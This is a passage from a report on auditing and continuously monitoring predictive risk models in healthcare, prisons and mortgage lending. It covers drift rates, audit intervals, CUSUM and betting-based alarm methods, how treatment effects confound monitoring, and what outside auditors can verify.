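Finally, an auditor needs an estimate of how fast the model's accuracy is changing. In Britain and Ireland, EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio halved in ten years, a fall of about 7% a year. After three years at that rate, the ratio would be 0.93³, or about 0.80, of its starting value. If hospitals can tolerate an error of 20%, a perfectly precise audit result would stay valid for about three years.

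A unit with 28 deaths a year needs 3.4 years of data to measure the ratio to within 20%, and the ratio shifts by more than 20% in that time. The result is an average over the whole period, so it describes the middle better than the end. By the last day of data collection, the ratio is already about 12% below that average.

An auditor can add up these delays to see how old the evidence is at publication, and how much of the three years is left:

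| Years | One unit | Four units together | PATTERN, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the collection period | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wait for outcomes | About 0 | About 0 | 3.0 |
| Analysis and publication | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Average age of the evidence | 2.2 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Time left before a 20% shift | 0.8 | 2.1 | None |

*Assumes a shift of 7% a year, and six months for analysis and publication in the surgical units.*

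The last row shows the longest time that can pass before the next report. The single unit should publish again within about ten months, but by then it will have only about 23 new deaths, and roughly three-quarters of the deaths in the new report would also have been in the old one. More frequent audits would give this unit little new information, and it can't solve the problem by choosing a different interval.

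Nobody has found that PATTERN's accuracy falls by 7% a year, so its column doesn't show that its results were out of date by August 2024. But the overprediction for Black men relative to white men, 6.6 percentage points for the 2019 releases, had been growing by about 1.4 points a year. If it continued to grow at that rate for another 5.4 years, it would have passed 14 points when the report came out. It may also have stopped growing or reversed, and the report's evidence is too old to show which happened.

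### When more frequent audits don't help

Four similar units that combine their data can measure the ratio in ten months instead of 3.4 years. This assumes the model is drifting in the same way in all of them. If three units have a ratio of 1 and the fourth has a ratio of 2, the pooled ratio is 1.25, which looks like a moderate problem in every unit instead of a serious one in a single unit. The auditor should therefore also publish each unit's ratio, with its wide confidence interval.

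Pooling also helps estimate the speed of drift. A single unit can hardly do this alone, because the difference between two results that are each uncertain by 20% is uncertain by about 28%. The unit would do better to use an estimate from national data.

An auditor can track some measures without waiting for outcomes, such as how many people score above the threshold, how often facts are missing, and how often staff overrule the score. These measures quickly reveal changes in the people or the records, but they can't reveal a change in risk among people with the same recorded facts. For example, EuroSCORE's rising predictions showed that the recorded patients looked sicker, but an auditor would have needed data on deaths to see that surgery had become safer.

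An outcome that can be measured sooner, such as arrests within one year, is usually better evidence than a change in the inputs. A hospital that predicts deaths within a year, for example, could look at deaths within 30 days. The auditor should first check in older data that the earlier and later outcomes rise and fall together.

An important change is reason to audit a model before the next scheduled date. For example, PATTERN, the Bureau of Prisons' risk model, uses data from SENTRY, the Bureau's decades-old records system. In July 2026, officials expected to finish moving to a new records system in September. The Bureau also plans software that will reassess every prisoner monthly. PATTERN's formula will stay the same, but a field that staff copy incorrectly or leave blank could change thousands of scores.

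The First Step Act requires the yearly review to cover any changes to the system, but it doesn't require a new review when the system changes. An auditor could check this change without arrest data. The Bureau could calculate everyone's score under the old and new systems on the same day and investigate every difference, as its research office did when it automated the scoring. That would take weeks, while testing the scores against outcomes would take at least another three years.

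### When drift isn't steady

The calculation for EuroSCORE assumes that the model's accuracy changes at the same rate every year. Heart surgery improved gradually over that decade, so the assumption is reasonable there. It fails in at least three situations.

A new records system, a pandemic or a different arrest policy can shift a model's accuracy by 20% in a month. With an audit every three years, such a shift would go unnoticed for a year and a half on average, and the next audit would mix cases from before and after it. If half the cases came from each period, the auditor would measure a shift of about 10% and might consider it tolerable.

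Drift can also speed up. PATTERN's gap for Black men grew by about 1 point a year between the 2014–2015 and 2017 prison releases, then by 1.8 points a year from 2017 to 2019. An audit interval based on the earlier rate would have been too long.

A model may also not drift at all. EuroSCORE II showed no substantial change in the Netherlands over seven years, so an interval based on the British figures would have produced unnecessary audits. Those audits would have cost money but not harmed patients, so the mistake wouldn't have been serious. An owner who wants a longer interval should first have to show several years of steady performance, and should return to the shorter interval after any important change.

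The first interval should be short because nobody knows how fast a new model will drift, and because errors in the software or data connections are most likely to show up soon after people start using it. Kopanitsa's hospital system for predicting transfers to intensive care lost some calibration in its first six months.

### Testing the model again at every site

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that good results at other hospitals don't show that a medical model will work at a new one. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards.

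Strong evidence supports the premise. The Covid-19 model's observed-to-expected ratio varied widely between groups of patients. Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so Emory could not have worked out which threshold to use from tests elsewhere, however many were run.

The main objection is that many hospitals are too small. The unit with 200 operations a year would need 17 years to measure its ratio to within 20%. If it validated the model every year, the results would be mostly noise.

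Partial pooling combines a hospital's own result with results from other hospitals, giving the hospital's own result more weight when it has more events. Suppose the model predicts 28 deaths in a year and 42 occur, a ratio of 1.5, while at other hospitals the ratio averages 1 and is nearly always between 0.7 and 1.5. On its own, the hospital's result is compatible with a true ratio from about 1.1 to 2.0. Combining it with the other hospitals' results gives a best estimate of about 1.3. The hospital should still look into the excess deaths, but it has less reason to stop using the model at once. With ten times as many deaths and the same ratio, the estimate would stay close to 1.5.

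Repeated local tests also get harder to interpret once doctors act on the scores and change the outcomes. The test done before the model goes into use doesn't have this problem, so it is the most valuable. Later tests need a comparison group, or at least a record of who got treatment because of the score.

A hospital that tests its own model isn't a third party. An outside auditor could repeat the test at a random sample of hospitals, which would cost much less than auditing all of them and would give every hospital a reason to be careful.

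Recurring local validation is useful, but it is a poor replacement for external validation. A hospital choosing between models has no experience with them, so it needs to know how they performed elsewhere. A large study across many sites can also show that a model is bad before hundreds of hospitals spend money testing it. The Covid-19 model's predictions were too extreme almost everywhere, and having each hospital discover this separately would have been wasteful.

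### Do frequent audits become paperwork?

Critics of regular audits worry that everyone will learn to produce the required document and stop looking for problems. Lam and colleagues describe one way this happens, using the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust". If outsiders can't see how an auditor works, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then someone has to audit the auditor.

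New York City went through this regress in two years. Employers published audits of their software, the city reviewed the audits, and the state audited the city's reviews. The city found one problem where the state found at least 17, so the city's review looks like the paperwork that critics fear. The state's work was also a routine government audit, but it found more because its staff read the original documents and formed their own opinion.

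PATTERN's history also supports the critics, but for a different reason. The first review found errors because the consultants went through the developers' code and data. The next three tested the tool's accuracy in much the same way, and each found that the general scales overpredict risk for Black people relative to white people. Repeating the tests was useful because it showed that the gap for men was larger in the fourth report than in the second. The gap grew even though the institute calls the disparity its "leading concern" and brought in another statistician in 2023 to help.

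More frequent reports would not have fixed this, because the law doesn't require the department to act when the gap reaches a particular size. A rule could set that threshold in advance. For example, if a yearly report showed that outcome rates for people with the same score differed by more than 5 percentage points between two large groups, the Attorney General would have six months to change the tool or publish reasons for keeping it.

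Much of a yearly audit can be automated. Once the consultants have written a program that calculates AUCs and compares groups, running it on another year of releases takes little effort. The auditor could use the time saved to examine a different question each year, such as whether officers write up the same behavior in the same way, or whether the new records system gives the same scores as the old one. The owner would know the date of the next audit but not its subject, so could not prepare by revising last year's documents.

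## Continuous evaluation between audits

Continuous auditing means automatically testing a model against stated criteria while people use it, instead of once a year. The idea comes from accounting, where auditors use software to check transactions soon after they happen. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from continuous monitoring, which managers use to find problems in their own operations. Auditors use continuous auditing to judge whether the managers' controls work.

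Continuous monitoring and continuous auditing can run on the same data and even the same program. They differ in who sets the criteria and who is told about failures. A hospital's sepsis team is monitoring its own model if it chooses the alarm limit and receives the alarms. The process is continuous auditing if an auditor chooses the limit and receives each alarm at the same time as the team. The software needs constant access to the organization's records, so the auditor is usually an employee and the audit is internal.

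### A monitoring system step by step

A complete system for a predictive risk model works like this:

1. Log every prediction: the inputs, the time, the model version, the score and what staff decided. Add the outcome when it becomes known.
2. Compare recent inputs and scores with those from a period when the model worked well.
3. As outcomes arrive, compare them with the predicted risks, for everyone and for each large group.
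4. Raise an alarm when a difference passes a limit that someone set in advance.
5. Investigate whether the people, the records, the outcome or the model has changed.
6. Repair the data, recalibrate the model or retrain it.
7. Test the result on cases that played no part in the repair, then start monitoring again.

Later evaluation of a model depends on what was logged while it was in use. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle Biopsies* gives a good list of what to log for a tool that looks for cancer in tissue samples. Besides the model version and its output, the hospital should record how it stained and scanned the sample, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and if so, why.

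Developers often log much less. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 software projects on GitHub whose code or discussions showed some concern for responsible AI. Of the projects' 5,733 calls to specialized libraries, only 2.1% concerned fairness, while 89.3% concerned privacy. The projects did not log measures of group fairness. An auditor can still calculate these measures later if the log has each person's score, outcome and group, but cannot recover the individual records from a logged average.

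Monitoring doesn't shorten the follow-up period. If the Bureau of Prisons tracked new arrests within one year of release, it could add a month of releases to its chart every month. At the 2019 rate, each month would add about 2,900 men, of whom about 830 would have been arrested again, enough to measure the rearrest rate to within 1.6 percentage points. The newest data would still describe people who left prison a year earlier, but that is much more recent than the roughly five-year-old releases behind the August 2024 report.

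### What input checks can show before outcomes arrive

Checks on the inputs give the earliest warning. They can show within a day that laboratory results have stopped arriving, that a clinic has started entering weights in pounds instead of kilograms, or that twice as many people as usual score above the threshold.

An alarm about a change in a model's inputs rarely shows what caused the change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, describes a website whose younger customers suddenly seem to visit less. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix for a few weeks, which is harmless. A competitor's sale could have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the database may have corrupted the records, and someone has to repair them. The model's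 inputs look much the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to check the marketing calendar and the error logs to find the cause.

Standard statistical tests also raise alarms about changes too small to matter when there is a lot of data. If a hospital network has 100,000 patients a month and their average age rises from 60.0 to 60.3, the change would be highly significant given a typical spread of ages, but it would hardly affect any model. Staff soon stop reading such alarms if they get them every week.

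The size of a change in the inputs does not determine how much it harms a model. Leest and colleagues note in their paper on model testing that losing a whole group of inputs may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating another input may damage it badly. Input checks also miss changes like the falling risk of death from heart surgery, which only data on deaths could reveal.

Some methods are meant to estimate accuracy without waiting for outcomes. Importance weighting uses earlier customers with known outcomes, giving more weight to those who resemble current customers. Optimal transport pairs each current customer with an earlier one and assumes that both have the same outcome. Leest and colleagues tried both methods on the music streaming service mentioned above, where a model predicts cancellations. They measured the error in each method's estimate of the F1 score, a kind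 of average of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate that runs from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the customers' listening records dropped to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

*Average error in the estimated F1 score, from Leest and colleagues.*

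Each method worked when its assumption about the cause was right and failed otherwise. When both changes happened together, the best estimate came from assuming nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each known fault on older data with known outcomes. This generally gave better estimates in their experiments, but it only works for faults someone has already noticed, so it can't replace real outcomes.

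### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

When outcomes do arrive, the operator can test whether accuracy has fallen. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write the hypothesis for such a test as:

*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*

*M*₀ is the model's performance before use, *M*₁ is its performance now, and *τ* is the largest acceptable drop in performance. The operator raises an alarm only if the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that performance has dropped by no more than *τ*.

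A test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the risk accumulates when a hospital runs a separate test every month. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the hospital tests five groups every month, it runs 60 tests a year, and the chance rises to 95%.

Suppose the hospital instead adds each month's cases to all the earlier ones and tests the whole set again. Because the tests overlap, the chance of a false alarm within a year falls from 46% to about 20%, but it approaches certainty if the testing continues forever. The 5% guarantee applies only to a single test at a time fixed in advance, and the hospital is testing repeatedly until it gets a significant result.

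The hospital could divide the 5% by twelve and run each test at about the 0.4% level. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes each test much less sensitive and covers only twelve tests. Monitoring continues indefinitely, so it needs a method that allows for an unlimited number of tests.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds up small signs of trouble until they amount to something. Suppose a hospital accepts a model as long as at least half of its alerts are right. The chart starts at zero and changes after each alert:

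*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is +1 if alert number *t* was false and −1 if it was right. The chart can't go below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't hide a later decline. If seven alerts are right, false, false, right, false, false and false, the chart reads 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The hospital raises an alarm when the chart reaches a limit.

The limit trades false alarms against delay. These are the average times for a hospital with 20 alerts a month:

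| Limit | False alarm, if 50% of alerts are right | Real alarm, if 40% are right | Real alarm, if 30% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.5 months | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
| 15 points | 12 months | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 30 points | 47 months | 7.0 months | 3.7 months |

*Calculated for an invented hospital that updates the chart after every alert.*

Raising the limit from 15 to 30 points makes false alarms almost four times rarer but roughly doubles the delay in detecting a bad model. The hospital should choose the limit by weighing the burden of an unnecessary investigation against the harm of using a bad model for a few more months.

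False alarms are also much rarer if the model is normally better than the hospital requires. If 60% of its alerts are right, a chart with a limit of 15 points gives a false alarm about once in 27 years instead of once a year. However, a decline from 60% to 50% would take a year, on average, to set off the alarm.

### Testing by betting

Another method treats monitoring as a gamble. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that fewer than half of the alerts are right:

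*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*(0.5 − *y*ₜ))

Here *W* is the gambler's money, *y*ₜ is 1 if the alert was right and 0 if it was false, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With a *λ* of 0.4, each false alert multiplies the money by 1.2 and each right one by 0.8. After each of the same seven alerts, the gambler has 0.80, 0.96, 1.15, 0.92, 1.11, 1.33 and 1.59.

The hospital raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 20 units. If at least half of the alerts are right, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so many gamblers playing this game would have at most 1 unit each on average. If more than one in 20 of them ever reached 20 units and stopped there, the average would be above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the model's whole life, however often the hospital checks. The hospital can choose any bets, as long as it chooses each one before it knows the outcome.

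*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives the general form, which replaces 0.5 with any value the auditor wants to test. Running a separate game against every possible value produces a confidence sequence, the set of values whose gamblers have not yet reached 20. It works like a 95% confidence interval, except that there is a 95% chance that it contains the true value at every look, not just at one.

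The stronger guarantee makes detection slower. With the bets in this example, the gambler needs about 50 alerts (2.5 months) to reach 20 if only 30% are right, and about 150 (7.5 months) if 40% are right. The CUSUM chart with a limit of 15 points takes 1.8 and 3.3 months. A monitor can also have a perfect guarantee against false alarms and be useless. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a gambler who never risks anything will never raise any alarm, true or false.

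A model that performs well at first also delays the betting method's detection of a later decline. If 60% of alerts are right during the first year, the gambler loses almost everything. If the share then drops to 30%, it takes about another year just to win back the original 1 unit. The CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its score cannot fall below zero. The operator can start a new betting game every month, but this gives up the lifetime guarantee against false alarms and limits only how often they occur on average.

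### A test on 1.3 million mortgages

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses betting to monitor models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and a model can predict too few early payoffs even if it ranks the loans as well as before. The bank then has to adjust the overall level of the predictions but may not need a new model.

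Xu separates these by taking the number of payoffs in a month as given and asking how likely it was that these particular loans would be the ones:

P(these loans | their number) = e^(*βT*) / *Z*(*β*)

Given the number of loans that paid off in a month, the probability that it was these particular loans is e^(*βT*)/*Z*. Here *β* is the calibration slope, *T* is the sum of the predicted log odds of the loans that paid off, and *Z* is the sum of e^(*βT*) over every possible set of the same number of loans. The overall level of risk cancels out, so a wave of refinancing isn't mistaken for a failure of the model. Each month the gambler's money is multiplied by the ratio of this probability at a lower slope to its value at the lowest acceptable slope.

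Xu used data from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, covering 1999 to 2025 to check how much of the month-to-month variation in AUC would occur even if the slope never changed. For a model retrained every January, a fixed slope reproduced 78% of the variation from 2004 to 2015 and 70% in later data. The intervals are wide (57% to 100% and 48% to 100%), but a manager who investigated every dip in the monthly AUC would probably be looking mostly at noise and changes in the mix of loans.

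Xu then restarted monitoring in January 2016. The alarm for the overall level went off in January 2018 for both the retrained model and a frozen model, which had not been updated since 2015. The alarm for a slope below the acceptable limit never went off for either model. A third monitor started a new confidence sequence every month and raised an alarm when no single slope was consistent with all of them. In April 2018 it detected a fall in the frozen model's slope, but there was no strong evidence that the slope had become unacceptable.

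If the slope never changes, this third monitor goes at least 20 months on average before a false alarm. The guarantees also assume that, given the month's overall level, loans pay off independently of one another.

### When staff act on the scores

All these methods can give misleading results when staff act on the scores, because successful treatment prevents the predicted outcome. In the hospital's CUSUM chart, every patient saved by treatment after an alert would count as a false alert and add a point, and these points would set off the chart's alarm even though the model had helped patients.

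The hospital could look only at patients who got no extra treatment, since their outcomes show what happens without it. But staff mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so the AUC among untreated patients may be very different from the AUC for everyone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, recommend monitoring calibration instead. The hospital compares untreated patients who have a given score with earlier untreated patients who had the same score. This is valid under either of two assumptions:

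- Among patients with the same score and recorded facts, the decision to treat has nothing to do with what would happen without treatment.
- Staff do use unrecorded information, but the resulting error stays constant. Suppose that 30% of all patients with a certain score would get worse without treatment, but only 25% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look ill. If the figure for untreated patients rises to 35% and the error is still 5 points, the true risk has risen to 40%.

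An auditor can't confirm either assumption from the hospital's records. In one simulation, doctors changed whom they treated just as the risk changed, and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. In another, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection took much longer if the risk had changed most among those patients, because hardly any of them were left untreated.

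Feng and colleagues also applied their method to old records from a hospital in San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then simulated monitoring it from December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, although the chart had been rising since May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm couldn't show which change mattered. The researchers had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm.

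In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare ways of monitoring a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. They simulated a sudden rise in risk and measured how quickly each method detected it. The method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when everyone's risk changed, partly because treatment had already lowered the model's positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

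Some of the better methods weight patients by how unusual their treatment was. If only one in ten patients of a certain kind goes without a follow-up appointment, each one who does counts as ten. These methods require every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated, which becomes less likely the more staff trust the model. The method that detected changes most reliably doesn't use these weights. It checks whether the predictions are too extreme for any group, but it can also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated from the start.

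Assigning treatment partly at random removes the need to assume anything about why doctors choose a treatment. It sped up detection when the risk had changed under the treatment doctors rarely chose, but slowed detection when the risk had changed under the usual one. All these comparisons used simulated patients, so they are better evidence about which methods can fail than about how long detection would take in a real hospital.

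An operator may not know whether its scores affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing this by intervening in a set number of cases, and repeating the test as the setting changes. The answer also matters for retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model retrained on patients whom treatment saved can learn to score them as if they had never been at risk, and then underestimate the danger for similar patients who may not get the treatment.

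### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best recent figures on monitoring come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report a national survey from 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyze the same survey and put the share of hospitals that did such monitoring at 58.1%, which seems to exclude hospitals that monitor only some of their models.

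These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is, because hospitals described their own practice, about half of those invited responded, and a single check after launch could count as "evaluation or monitoring". Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and such hospitals are unlikely to notice when the supplier changes a model.

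Interviews suggest that much of the monitoring is informal. Most of the institutions studied in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used improvised methods. An official at a large academic medical center recalled that the center had monitored nothing about five years earlier. It then decided to "just check it once a year", which the official now considered too crude.

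Suppliers don't always plan for monitoring either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Coordinated public programs are rare. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches to promote the development, adoption* describes Catalonia as a notable exception because it offers evaluation as a national service, though the service is still at an early stage.

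Many models need monitoring. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 70% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

### What an outside auditor can still check

If an operator measures its model every day, an outside auditor who repeats the same calculation once a year adds little. The auditor can do more good by checking whether the monitoring would detect a problem and whether anyone would respond.

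The auditor should check the log first, because every other check depends on it. The number of logged scores can be compared with an independent count, such as hospital admissions from billing records. If the hospital had 31,000 admissions and the log has 28,000 scores, someone should explain the missing 3,000. The auditor should also look for missing outcomes, because an operator could make its chart look better by recording unfavorable outcomes late. A random sample of the recorded outcomes should be checked against the original files.

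The alarm rule also needs to be tested. An auditor could copy last year's log and, from July onward, change one in five correct alerts to false ones. In the invented hospital, this lowers the share of alerts that are correct from 50% to 40%, so the chart with a limit of 15 points should raise an alarm in about three months. If the operator's real system raises no alarm until December, its limits are too loose or its software is broken. Without such a test, an auditor can't tell whether three years without an alarm mean that the model works or that the monitor has failed.

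Auditors should then find out what happened after each alarm. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends naming in advance two or three conditions that automatically trigger a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration, and making a standing group responsible for acting on them. An auditor can check the alarms against that group's minutes. According to Leest and colleagues' review, engineers often base alarm rules on their own judgment and record them only in chat messages or personal notes. An outsider then can't tell whether someone ignored an alarm for a good reason or raised its limit to make it stop. Teams should therefore record a date, a name and a reason for every change to a limit.

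When a model is updated frequently, an audit soon describes a version that is no longer in use. When Feng and colleagues retrained the nausea model after every 10 patients, its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.63, and they detected no change in calibration. Retraining can also hide shifts in risk. In their simulations, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large shift. After a small shift, more than half of the runs never raised an alarm, often because the updates had already repaired the model. This is good for patients, but an auditor who sees no alarms shouldn't conclude that risk has stayed the same.

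Feng and colleagues insist on separate data for updating and monitoring a model, and used 40% of the nausea patients for updating and 60% for monitoring. An auditor can check this separation if the log shows which cases went into each update. Otherwise, the operator may be testing the model on cases already used to update it.

An auditor can also run the audited version and the current one on the same recent cases and count the people whom the two versions place on different sides of the threshold. Comparing only the totals on each side can hide these changes, because moves in opposite directions cancel out, as most did when the consultants corrected PATTERN's weights. If many people change sides, the auditor needs to recheck the earlier findings about error rates and groups, even if calibration has held steady.

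Cen and Alur argue that black-box access suits continual auditing because the auditor can keep using the same test when the developer changes how it builds the model. For example, the auditor could send the same few hundred invented cases to the live system every night. If the scores changed, the auditor would know by morning that there had been an unannounced update, but would need real outcomes to tell whether the new version was better or worse.

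It is safer for an auditor who receives every alarm to report the problem, leave the repair to the operator, and test the repaired model afterward. An auditor who helped fix the model would be judging the results of their own advice at the next audit, as the consultants did when they revalidated the version of PATTERN that they had corrected.
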